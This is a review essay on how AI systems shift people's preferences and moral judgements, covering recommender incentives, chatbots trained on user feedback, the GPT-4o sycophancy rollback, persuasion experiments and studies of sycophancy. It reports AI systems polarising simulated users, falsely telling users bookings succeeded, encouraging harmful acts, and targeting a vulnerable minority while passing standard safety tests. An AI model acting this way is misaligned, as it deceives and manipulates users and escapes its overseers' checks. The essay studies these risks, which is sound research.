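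Scoring by Bob's initial preferences can reward the system for keeping him a conspiracy theorist. If the company records his preferences before he becomes one, conspiracies score −300 over three steps and doing nothing scores 30, so the system leaves him alone. If it first records them afterward, conspiracies score 300 and doing nothing scores −300. If Bob then stopped believing the conspiracies by chance, the system would earn reward by converting him back, whatever he now wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months might not free him, because if the system has kept him in his beliefs, he will say that he wants to keep them. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, assistants held people back because their estimates were out of date, whereas here the objective itself rewards the system for keeping Bob as he is.

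Serving someone's initial preferences can even give a system an incentive to change that person. Derek, another character in the paper, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him long after he had come to dislike it.

Training on human comparisons has a different weakness. People usually compare answers after reading them, so the method resembles scoring a conversation by the person's state at the end. Under that scoring, one push is enough to make converting Bob the higher-scoring option, because he gives the push 100 once he is converted, whereas an unconverted Bob gives 10 to being left alone.

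The most troubling example has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her to exercise, she becomes energetic and is glad it did. Many people who object to what happened to Bob would object less to Diana's case, but a formula that uses only the scores must treat them alike. Any objective that protects Bob by forbidding influence also prevents the trainer from nudging Diana. To distinguish the two cases, a designer would need information about how each change came about, which Ammann's criterion of self-determination requires.

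### Simulated news and recommendations

The examples of Bob and Diana show what an optimal system would do, but not whether real training methods would find such strategies. Researchers first studied that question in simulated recommender systems.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender can predict clicks better either by understanding its users or by making them easier to predict. The paper tests whether training a system only on immediate results keeps it from using the second method. In a simple game, a learner could give up half a point now to gain a whole point on the next turn. A learner that considers only the current turn should refuse, and under ordinary training learners almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and repeatedly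 replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners then gave up the half point, although their own objective still covered only the current turn. Learners that happened to do this had scored better, so they were copied more often.

The researchers repeated the comparison in a toy news service, where showing people an article always increased their interest in its topic and people came back more often if they liked what they saw. With selection among 20 recommenders, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, selection increased the drift only among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers had built drift into the simulation, so users' interests would have changed even without selection. They found that selection among short-sighted systems can increase this drift,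 which supports Ammann's point about where to draw the boundary.

Kasirzadeh and Evans rewarded their recommender for clicks across a series of 30 recommendations to each simulated user. For each recommendation, it chose between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. The simulation also included a polarisation effect, based on studies in which people who saw a lot of opposing political content became more attached to their own side.

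The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying a user's political leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but made them more left-wing. It spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and did not try to shift centrists because the simulation gave it no way to polarise them. It followed the same phases with users it had not encountered in training.

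A simple recommender that chose at random for the first third of the session, then stayed with whichever source had got the most clicks per recommendation, did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy when a safer one would have earned similar reward. The result also means that a company looking for a safer recommender might not have to give up much, since manipulation brought little benefit over a crude rule.

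*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that maximised engagement over a whole series of interactions with one that considered only the next choice. The far-sighted recommender achieved more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But when the same choices were scored by the preferences users had at the start, it got −0.08 and the short-sighted one got 1.99. The scores were similar, −1.09 against 2.01, under the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations, a stand-in for having no recommender. The far-sighted system had shifted users towards preferences that made their choices less random and engagement easier to get. The short-sighted one also moved them in that direction, though less, so this side effect can be large even when a system isn't rewarded for planning ahead.

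The results of these simulations depend on how the researchers designed the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues assumed that people drift towards preferences that are convenient to have, and chose a set-up in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to change users. The experiments show that ordinary training methods can find and use ways to earn more reward by changing the user, when such ways exist. Only data from real people can settle how much this would work on them.

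### Language models and simulated users

A chatbot has far more ways to affect someone than a recommender that chooses between three news sources. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already undergone safety training. Another language model played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations with the altered chatbot, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They prepared about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

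- In therapy-like conversations, users badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of answers that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users who wanted to book a trip gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted that the booking tool had failed. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
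- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
- Users asked about politics in ways that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about three times as many as the Llama model.

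In a more realistic version of the therapy conversations, only 2 per cent of users approved of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At first the descriptions implied that these users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed such hints. This kind of targeting is difficult to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, this chatbot scored no worse than the original model.

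Williams and colleagues tried two obvious precautions, and neither worked reliably. First, they mixed conventional safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. The chatbot's scores on standard safety tests improved, but it remained harmful in therapy conversations. Second, they had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed.

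When the researchers asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The training explains this behaviour without an intention to manipulate. The written reasoning seems to show such an intention, but a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces an answer.

These results tell us less about changing people's values than the severity of the behaviour suggests. In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot went along with wishes and opinions that users already had, and in most of the booking conversations it hid a failure. Only the advice task closely matches Bob's example, in which the system changes someone and then gets a better rating from the changed person. Williams and colleagues set up that task so that users who took the harmful step had a good experience and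 rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which they call unrealistic. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and the researchers did not measure whether the simulated users' priorities had changed. When they tried training over as many as ten steps, training was too unstable to make the chatbot noticeably more harmful than the shorter training had.

### What simulated users leave open

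A simulated user approves of harmful encouragement because someone prompted it to, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would give such advice a thumbs-up, or whether they would still approve a month later. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, citing their result with 2 per cent of users. This is a good answer to the objection that most people are sensible, but it assumes that such a minority exists and rates consistently enough for training to pick up the pattern among all the other feedback.

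El and Zou (2025) are more optimistic about simulated people in *Moloch's Bargain*, and cite research in which language models reproduced aspects of human thought and group behaviour. But a simulation could predict people's immediate reactions well and still be wrong about how their values develop over a year. Such predictions are hard to check because few records follow real people's values over long periods of chatbot use. A language model that plays a user also has no job, friends or family to pull it back towards what it used to care about.

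Evidence from real people addresses a narrower question, whether training on approval leads to behaviour that gains approval without serving the user. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human judgements could make language models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test in a working product. The developers trained a model to predict which messages would receive a "Love" reaction from users, and used its predictions as part of a chatbot's reward. They then randomly assigned users to the ordinary chatbot, a moderately trained version or an aggressively trained version, and tested each on at least a million prompts. The more weight the prediction had in training, the more "Love" reactions the chatbot received. The aggressive version also began to end conversations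 unnecessarily, perhaps because friendly goodbyes attract "Love" reactions. The test counted reactions but did not track what happened to the users who left them.

### The GPT-4o update

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that gave user feedback more weight in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

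The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also increased the sycophancy.

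OpenAI's automated tests before release generally gave good results, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Ratings and usage from a small group of users suggested that they liked the new version, while some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about a day.

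The episode resembles the experiment by Krueger and colleagues because user approval counted twice, first as a reward in training and again when the company chose whether to keep the new version. A model that pleased people but gave them worse advice had an advantage both times, so the users' trial could not be an independent check on the ratings.

This is evidence that training on user approval can make a widely used assistant give worse advice, although OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The account does not show that anyone's values changed, or that the model had learned to change them, because a flattering answer can earn a thumbs-up without changing the user.

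After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback. That should discourage flattery that people come to resent. But Bob was satisfied in the long term too, and a system rewarded for satisfaction months later has more time to increase its reward by making its users easier to satisfy.

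## Conversations that shift moral judgements

A chatbot can change people without being rewarded for it. Whoever writes its instructions can tell it to argue for a particular moral view, and the person it talks to may never see those instructions. Since late 2022, researchers have tested how well this works on people. Most of their experiments measure moral judgements rather than values.

### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

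The earliest experiments used the trolley problem. In its "switch" version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

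For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers showed each of their American participants one of these answers, attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral adviser, and asked for a verdict. In the bridge version of the trolley problem, the advice reversed the majority's view, even when participants knew that it came from a chatbot. Four in five participants said they would have reached the same verdict without any advice, but the verdicts participants said they would have reached on their own also tended to match the advice they had read.

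The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. This excluded careless readers, but people swayed by the advice may also have remembered it better, which would exaggerate its influence. Because every participant read some advice, the experiment measured the difference between two groups, not how far the advice had moved either one.

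ChatGPT's advice seems to have shifted people's judgements whether or not it came with an argument. In a second experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave some people the full answer and others only the recommendation. With the argument, 70 per cent approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT advised it and 27 per cent when ChatGPT advised against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent, which were not significantly different. The researchers suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that gets them out of it. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's, although judgements based on negative emotions were harder to change.

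The trolley problem is unusual because few people have a settled view of it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested everyday dilemmas instead. Participants trusted human advisers more than AI, but both persuaded them equally. In a later experiment in the paper, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, while absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. People therefore seem to check that advice isn't ridiculous, but may not weigh the reasons for it.

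### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

In all these experiments, people received advice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong instead instructed a chatbot to change people's minds. Fifty-three adults with an average age of 23 each considered eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was on a nine-point scale, and how much punishment it deserved. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and then rated the act again.

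For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act itself. If the participant's first rating was above 5, the researchers told the chatbot to encourage leniency, for example by bringing up the motives of the person who did the act and the pressures on them. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot pressed for strictness by bringing up harm and neglected duties. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. The researchers' instructions described the chatbot as a neutral, empathetic coach and told it not to reveal which way it was steering. For the other four acts, a second chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

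Forty-seven participants rated the same acts again 14 to 16 days later. Twenty-one of them had given no first rating below 5 to the acts under discussion, so the chatbot had never argued for strictness with them on that basis. The average immorality ratings of the other 26 were as follows:

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
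| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Both shifts were statistically significant straight after the conversation and at the follow-up. Among all 47, the move towards leniency was slightly larger, from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81. According to the abstract, the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, and the standardised effect sizes did increase. But the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given straight after the conversation, so the data support at most the conclusion that the effects persisted.

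### Whether the chatbot caused the shift

The design has a weakness, because each participant's first rating decided which way the chatbot argued. Any single rating depends partly on chance, such as mood or a hasty reading. If someone who would usually rate the manager's favouritism at 6.5 gives it 7.5 one morning, their next rating will probably be lower, even if the conversation has no effect. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. This effect, called regression to the mean, would move ratings in the same direction that the chatbot was instructed to argue.

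The study's overall measure of persuasion does not rule this out. For the acts that the chatbot discussed, Teng and colleagues counted any movement in its intended direction as positive, so a high rating that fell and a low rating that rose both added to the score. For the neutral conversations, they counted rises as positive and falls as negative. Chance movements towards the middle would therefore look like persuasion for the discussed acts but largely cancel out for the neutral conversations. The average in the table's bottom row could be steady for the same reason.

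A supplementary analysis partly addresses the problem by splitting the neutral ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below 5. Neither group changed significantly over the five-minute conversation, but the ratings the chatbot tried to change did, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the immediate shift.

The follow-up evidence is weaker. Between the end of the session and the follow-up, high ratings in the neutral group fell significantly, perhaps because participants had forgotten their first answers, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered barely changed. Teng and colleagues take this contrast as a sign of lasting persuasion, but it also means that the gap between the groups was narrowing. Testing whether the effect lasted would require comparing the change from the first rating to the last with the change in neutral ratings that started equally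 high or low, which the paper does not report. Choosing at random whether the chatbot pushed ratings up or down would have avoided this problem.

Participants in the neutral conversations also had no time to think about the act. Five minutes of discussion with anyone might soften an extreme first verdict, since most wrongs have both excuses and victims that people overlook when they rate quickly. A better comparison would be a chatbot that discussed the same act without taking a side. Because participants rated the same act twice within minutes, they may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

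Teng and colleagues suggest that the influence went unnoticed, because participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and equally convincing. This is weak evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is pushing a view and still like it, and 53 people are too few to rule out a small difference. The researchers could have asked participants directly what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

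Opinions about punishment changed less consistently. There was a modest overall shift straight after the conversation, but it had disappeared two weeks later. Participants whom the chatbot had urged to be strict wanted significantly more punishment only at the follow-up, and those whom it had urged to be lenient did not significantly change their minds. This may be because the instructions concerned immorality, not punishment. But if participants had come to care more about fairness or cruelty, their views on punishment should probably have changed too.

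### From verdicts to values

If a participant lowers her rating of the manager from 7 to 5, the rating alone doesn't show why. She may have come to care less about fairness. But the scenario is a single sentence, and the chatbot has been asking about the manager's motives and circumstances, so she may now be imagining a man whose niece is about to lose her home, and judging this new case by her old values. She may also have decided that 7 was too harsh compared with her other ratings, or she may value fairness as much as ever but have a new view of what it requires within a family.

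If her values had changed, she should also judge differently in cases the chatbot had never mentioned, answer a general questionnaire about values differently, and make different choices when she has to give something up. Teng and colleagues measured none of these, so their data can't support the full claim in their title. Rahman and colleagues did measure how people prioritized different values, and most of the shift had disappeared by the next task.

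In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring a general outlook. They built one chatbot that argued from moral rules, under which some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and a utilitarian one that argued for whatever produces the most well-being overall. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each person was randomly assigned one of the chatbots and discussed each dilemma with it before judging that dilemma again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. The two groups' judgements moved apart, and regression to the mean cannot explain this because the groups were assigned at random.

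In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a larger benefit. In the other half, a similar act brings too little benefit to justify it under either rule-based or utilitarian morality. People score high on rule-based morality if they reject the harm every time, and high on utilitarian morality if they accept it only when the benefit is large. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule-based score from −0.23 to 0.60, and it was still 0.37 two weeks later. The utilitarian chatbot raised the utilitarian score from −0.24 to 0.60, and it was 0.44 after the same interval. Roughly three-quarters of the change therefore remained. But participants were judging dilemmas they had already discussed, so some may have just remembered their conclusions.

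A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the effect carried over to topics the chatbots had not discussed. After the dilemmas, participants gave their opinions on 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. Those who had talked to the rule-based chatbot had higher rule-based scores than those who had talked to no chatbot. People with higher scores were less favourable to the new policies, whatever their political slant. Lyu and colleagues suggest that rule-based thinkers prefer to leave things as they are because a change might wrong someone. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect on policy views.

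A change that carries over from trolley problems to vaccination looks more like a change in values than a new rating for one manager does, but Lyu and colleagues' evidence for it is indirect. They estimated how much of the chatbot's influence on policy opinions passed through the rule-based scores. This estimate depends on the correlation between participants' scores and opinions, which were collected in the same session. People who refuse to harm one person to save five may also be more cautious or more religious, and either trait could explain their opposition to new policies.

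### What persuades people, and for how long

The longest follow-up of AI persuasion comes from a study of political opinions, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI systems and skilled human debaters tried to change British people's views on policy in written conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

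About a seventh of the AI's effect from a single conversation therefore remained. Moral judgements may fade at a different rate, and nobody has tracked them for that long after a persuasive chatbot conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect, which matters more for people who consult an assistant every day.

Conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking to GPT-4o changed political opinions 41 per cent more than reading a fixed message it had written, and the advantage was 52 per cent with GPT-4.5. The amount of text matters too. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI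 to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasiveness correlated closely with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they were accurate, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims.

This seems to conflict with the finding that ChatGPT's recommendation worked as well without reasons as with them. One possible explanation is that facts bear more directly on policy, whereas no further information will settle the trolley problem, so people without a firm view may follow a recommendation even when it comes without reasons. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, report results that fit this explanation. They asked 130 younger and older adults for verdicts on the two trolley cases and then showed them ChatGPT's arguments for the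 opposite view. About a third reversed their verdict in each case. People who had been less confident in their first answer were more likely to reverse it, but general trust in AI made no detectable difference.

Some of these reversals were probably small. The scale had six points and no midpoint, so someone who moved from 3 to 4 had reversed their verdict. The researchers also didn't have a comparison group judge the cases twice without the arguments, so the study doesn't show how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

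### Whether people act differently

Someone who has come to care more about strangers should be willing to give something up for them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and others with nobody. Participants promised an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, even though people found ChatGPT much more convincing than the human advisers. The evidence for no effect was weak to moderate, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

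The researchers had not told ChatGPT to persuade anyone. When they asked the model directly to make the decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it recommended giving an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that it had adapted to the views of the people it was talking to. A model's own answers to moral questions may therefore poorly predict the advice it gives users.

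An AI instructed to persuade people can change what they do, at least when little is at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues told an AI to raise money for Save the Children from people who had just earned a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the fundraisers. Language models also outperformed people at donation appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026).

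Changing someone's opinion and changing their behaviour seem to require different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI made people more likely to act on a cause, for example by signing a petition. But the models and conversation styles that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour most. A shift on a nine-point scale of immorality is therefore weak evidence that someone will behave differently at work the next day. Ordinary users may also pay less attention than study participants. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), which concerns chatbot conversations with people who post abusive comments online, notes that almost all research on AI persuasion has relied on paid participants in laboratory settings.

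### Persuasion that improves judgement

Some moral judgements are hasty or unfair, and a conversation with an AI that corrects them is no more suspect than a frank talk with a friend. People already think well of AI's moral advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), 187 people, including scholars and clergy, compared GPT-4's advice on dilemmas from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist with the columnist's own. The participants rated the two about equally useful, and 57 per cent preferred the AI's when they had to choose. But advice can seem useful and still be wrong, and it is hard to assess whether moral advice is right.

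Landes and colleagues propose a different standard. People who change their minds because the reasons convince them may come to understand the question better, while those who only defer to the chatbot learn nothing and may even get worse at judging for themselves. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that some scholars argue, for this reason, that an AI moral adviser should ask questions and challenge assumptions without giving verdicts.

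Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tested with 400 people whether talking to a chatbot could increase intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. The chatbot explained the idea, then questioned participants as they applied it to examples and invented their own. A comparison group spent the same time on an unrelated conversation. On a seven-point questionnaire, humility rose by 0.26 points in the first group and 0.07 in the comparison group, and the gap was the same two weeks later. About 15 per cent of the first group improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 5 per cent of the comparison group.

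The participants in the conversation about humility knew its topic and supplied many of the examples themselves, so they could question where it was leading. The Hong Kong chatbot hid its aim and would have argued the opposite if the first rating had been different. By Ammann's criterion of self-determination, the conversation about humility is a much more legitimate influence, even if both had made people wiser.

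Mahjabin and Baten also used a general questionnaire, whose scores barely changed in the comparison group, so their result is better evidence about a lasting disposition than new verdicts on familiar scenarios would be. But the questionnaire relies on people's descriptions of themselves, and participants who have just learned in a conversation why humility is admirable may describe themselves as humble without listening any better in their next argument.

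## Flattery and the handing over of moral judgement

Most of the chatbots in the persuasion experiments had instructions to push people in a particular direction. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, but people still bring their quarrels and doubts to it. It may agree with them, or they may ask it to decide for them.

A man who has fallen out with his brother over their mother's care might tell an AI assistant what he said during the row, and read in reply that anyone under that much strain would have snapped. He had been half inclined to ring his brother and apologise, and now he sees less reason to. The flattery helps him keep the judgement he arrived with. Or he might ask the assistant which of them was in the wrong, whether he owes his brother a visit and what a good son would do, accepting each answer before asking the next question. He then ends up with moral judgements he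 hasn't formed himself. Flattery can lead to this kind of reliance, because an adviser who approves of what people do is pleasant to consult.

### How often assistants side with the user

Researchers used to measure sycophancy mainly by whether a model agreed with a stated claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what they call social sycophancy, a broader category that covers approval of the user's actions, outlook or self-image. If a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the model has both contradicted and flattered the user.

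Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models three collections of messages. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was probably about 87 per cent. The paper describes the gap as a 48 per cent increase, but its chart shows 48 as the difference from the human rate, in percentage points. The second collection came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The third collection described harmful actions, including lying and forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47 per cent of them.

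The approval is often indirect. Stanford (2026) describes a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they had no job. The model's reply described this as unconventional but attributed it to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The Decoder reported another case, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply instead praised the intention to clean up and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

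These rates leave out every answer that took no explicit side, which for a typical model meant dropping about 70 per cent of its answers to the general questions. The human rate on the Reddit disputes is zero because of how the researchers chose them, and a second group of people would have sided with some of the posters too. Cheng and colleagues report that the pattern held when they counted the ambiguous answers and when they used paid raters as the comparison. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, on models that companies have since replaced. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next but has not disappeared.

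It is also unclear how often an assistant should agree. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng questioned the study's method and interpretation. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right human comparison depends on the assistant's role, and that people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute. A close friend might be gentler than a stranger, or franker because the friendship has to continue after the advice is given.

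### Experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then tested how approval affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. An earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported two of these experiments. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, where the community had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or took the community's view. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

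In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving someone out or meddling in somebody else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair matters by apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing something about themselves. The table gives the effect of approval compared with disapproval.

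| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew far more about the dispute than the chatbot did. The same tendency appeared in participants' letters to the other person, in which 75 per cent of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had met with approval. Neither a warm tone nor the label made a detectable difference to either judgement, although people thought less of a reply when they believed that an AI had written it.

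The comparison with a disapproving chatbot makes the results harder to interpret. According to the preprint, the researchers told this chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap of 1.04 points could mean that approval made people more self-righteous, that condemnation made them doubt themselves, or both. Ratings from before the conversation would have helped to separate these effects. A neutral chatbot would have too, but when Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval.

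No one established who was at fault in the real conflicts, either. The researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous ones, and the disapproving chatbot condemned people whether or not they deserved it, so some of those who became keener to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence that approval can mislead, because outsiders had agreed on a verdict. However, participants in those disputes had no real relationship to lose.

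A participant who feels more in the right has changed a moral judgement about one episode, but may care about fairness and the other person as much as before. In an exploratory analysis, the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which suggests how this could happen. The man who quarrelled with his brother might value loyalty as much as ever but not think about what the row was like for his brother. Myra Cheng, the study's lead author, worries that such advice will make people worse at handling uncomfortable situations, because friction can be good for a relationship. That would be a lasting change, and the experiments did not follow participants over time to look for one.

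Participants preferred the chatbot that approved of them. In the live conversations, they rated its answers about 9 per cent higher for quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence and morals more. Many called it objective or fair. In the experiment with labelled replies, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. But the alternative was a chatbot instructed to condemn them, so these ratings do not show that people would choose flattery over fair and tactful criticism.

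### Asking Claude for verdicts

A man who asks an assistant which brother was in the wrong is handing over a moral judgement as well as looking for approval. To find out how often people do this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1,499,397 conversations on Claude's consumer service from between 12 and 19 December 2025. No researcher read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those that had little to do with the user's beliefs, values or decisions, such as routine coding, and those in which the user meant harm. It kept 110,233, about 7 per cent.

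A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the rating was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that a distortion had occurred. Finally, it described what the user and Claude had done, and software grouped similar descriptions so that the researchers could study the patterns without seeing anyone's messages.

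For value judgements, the severity rating depends mainly on how much of the judgement the user delegates. A case is mild if the user asks once whether it was rude to stop replying to a date and gets a confident yes. In a moderate case, a user might spend eight messages on a conflict over a sister's wedding, asking whether it was wrong to skip work, whether that was selfish and whether the family is right to be angry. In a severe case, the user relies on Claude's moral judgement across several areas of life, or says outright that they trust it more than their own. Anthropic gives these approximate rates.

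| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

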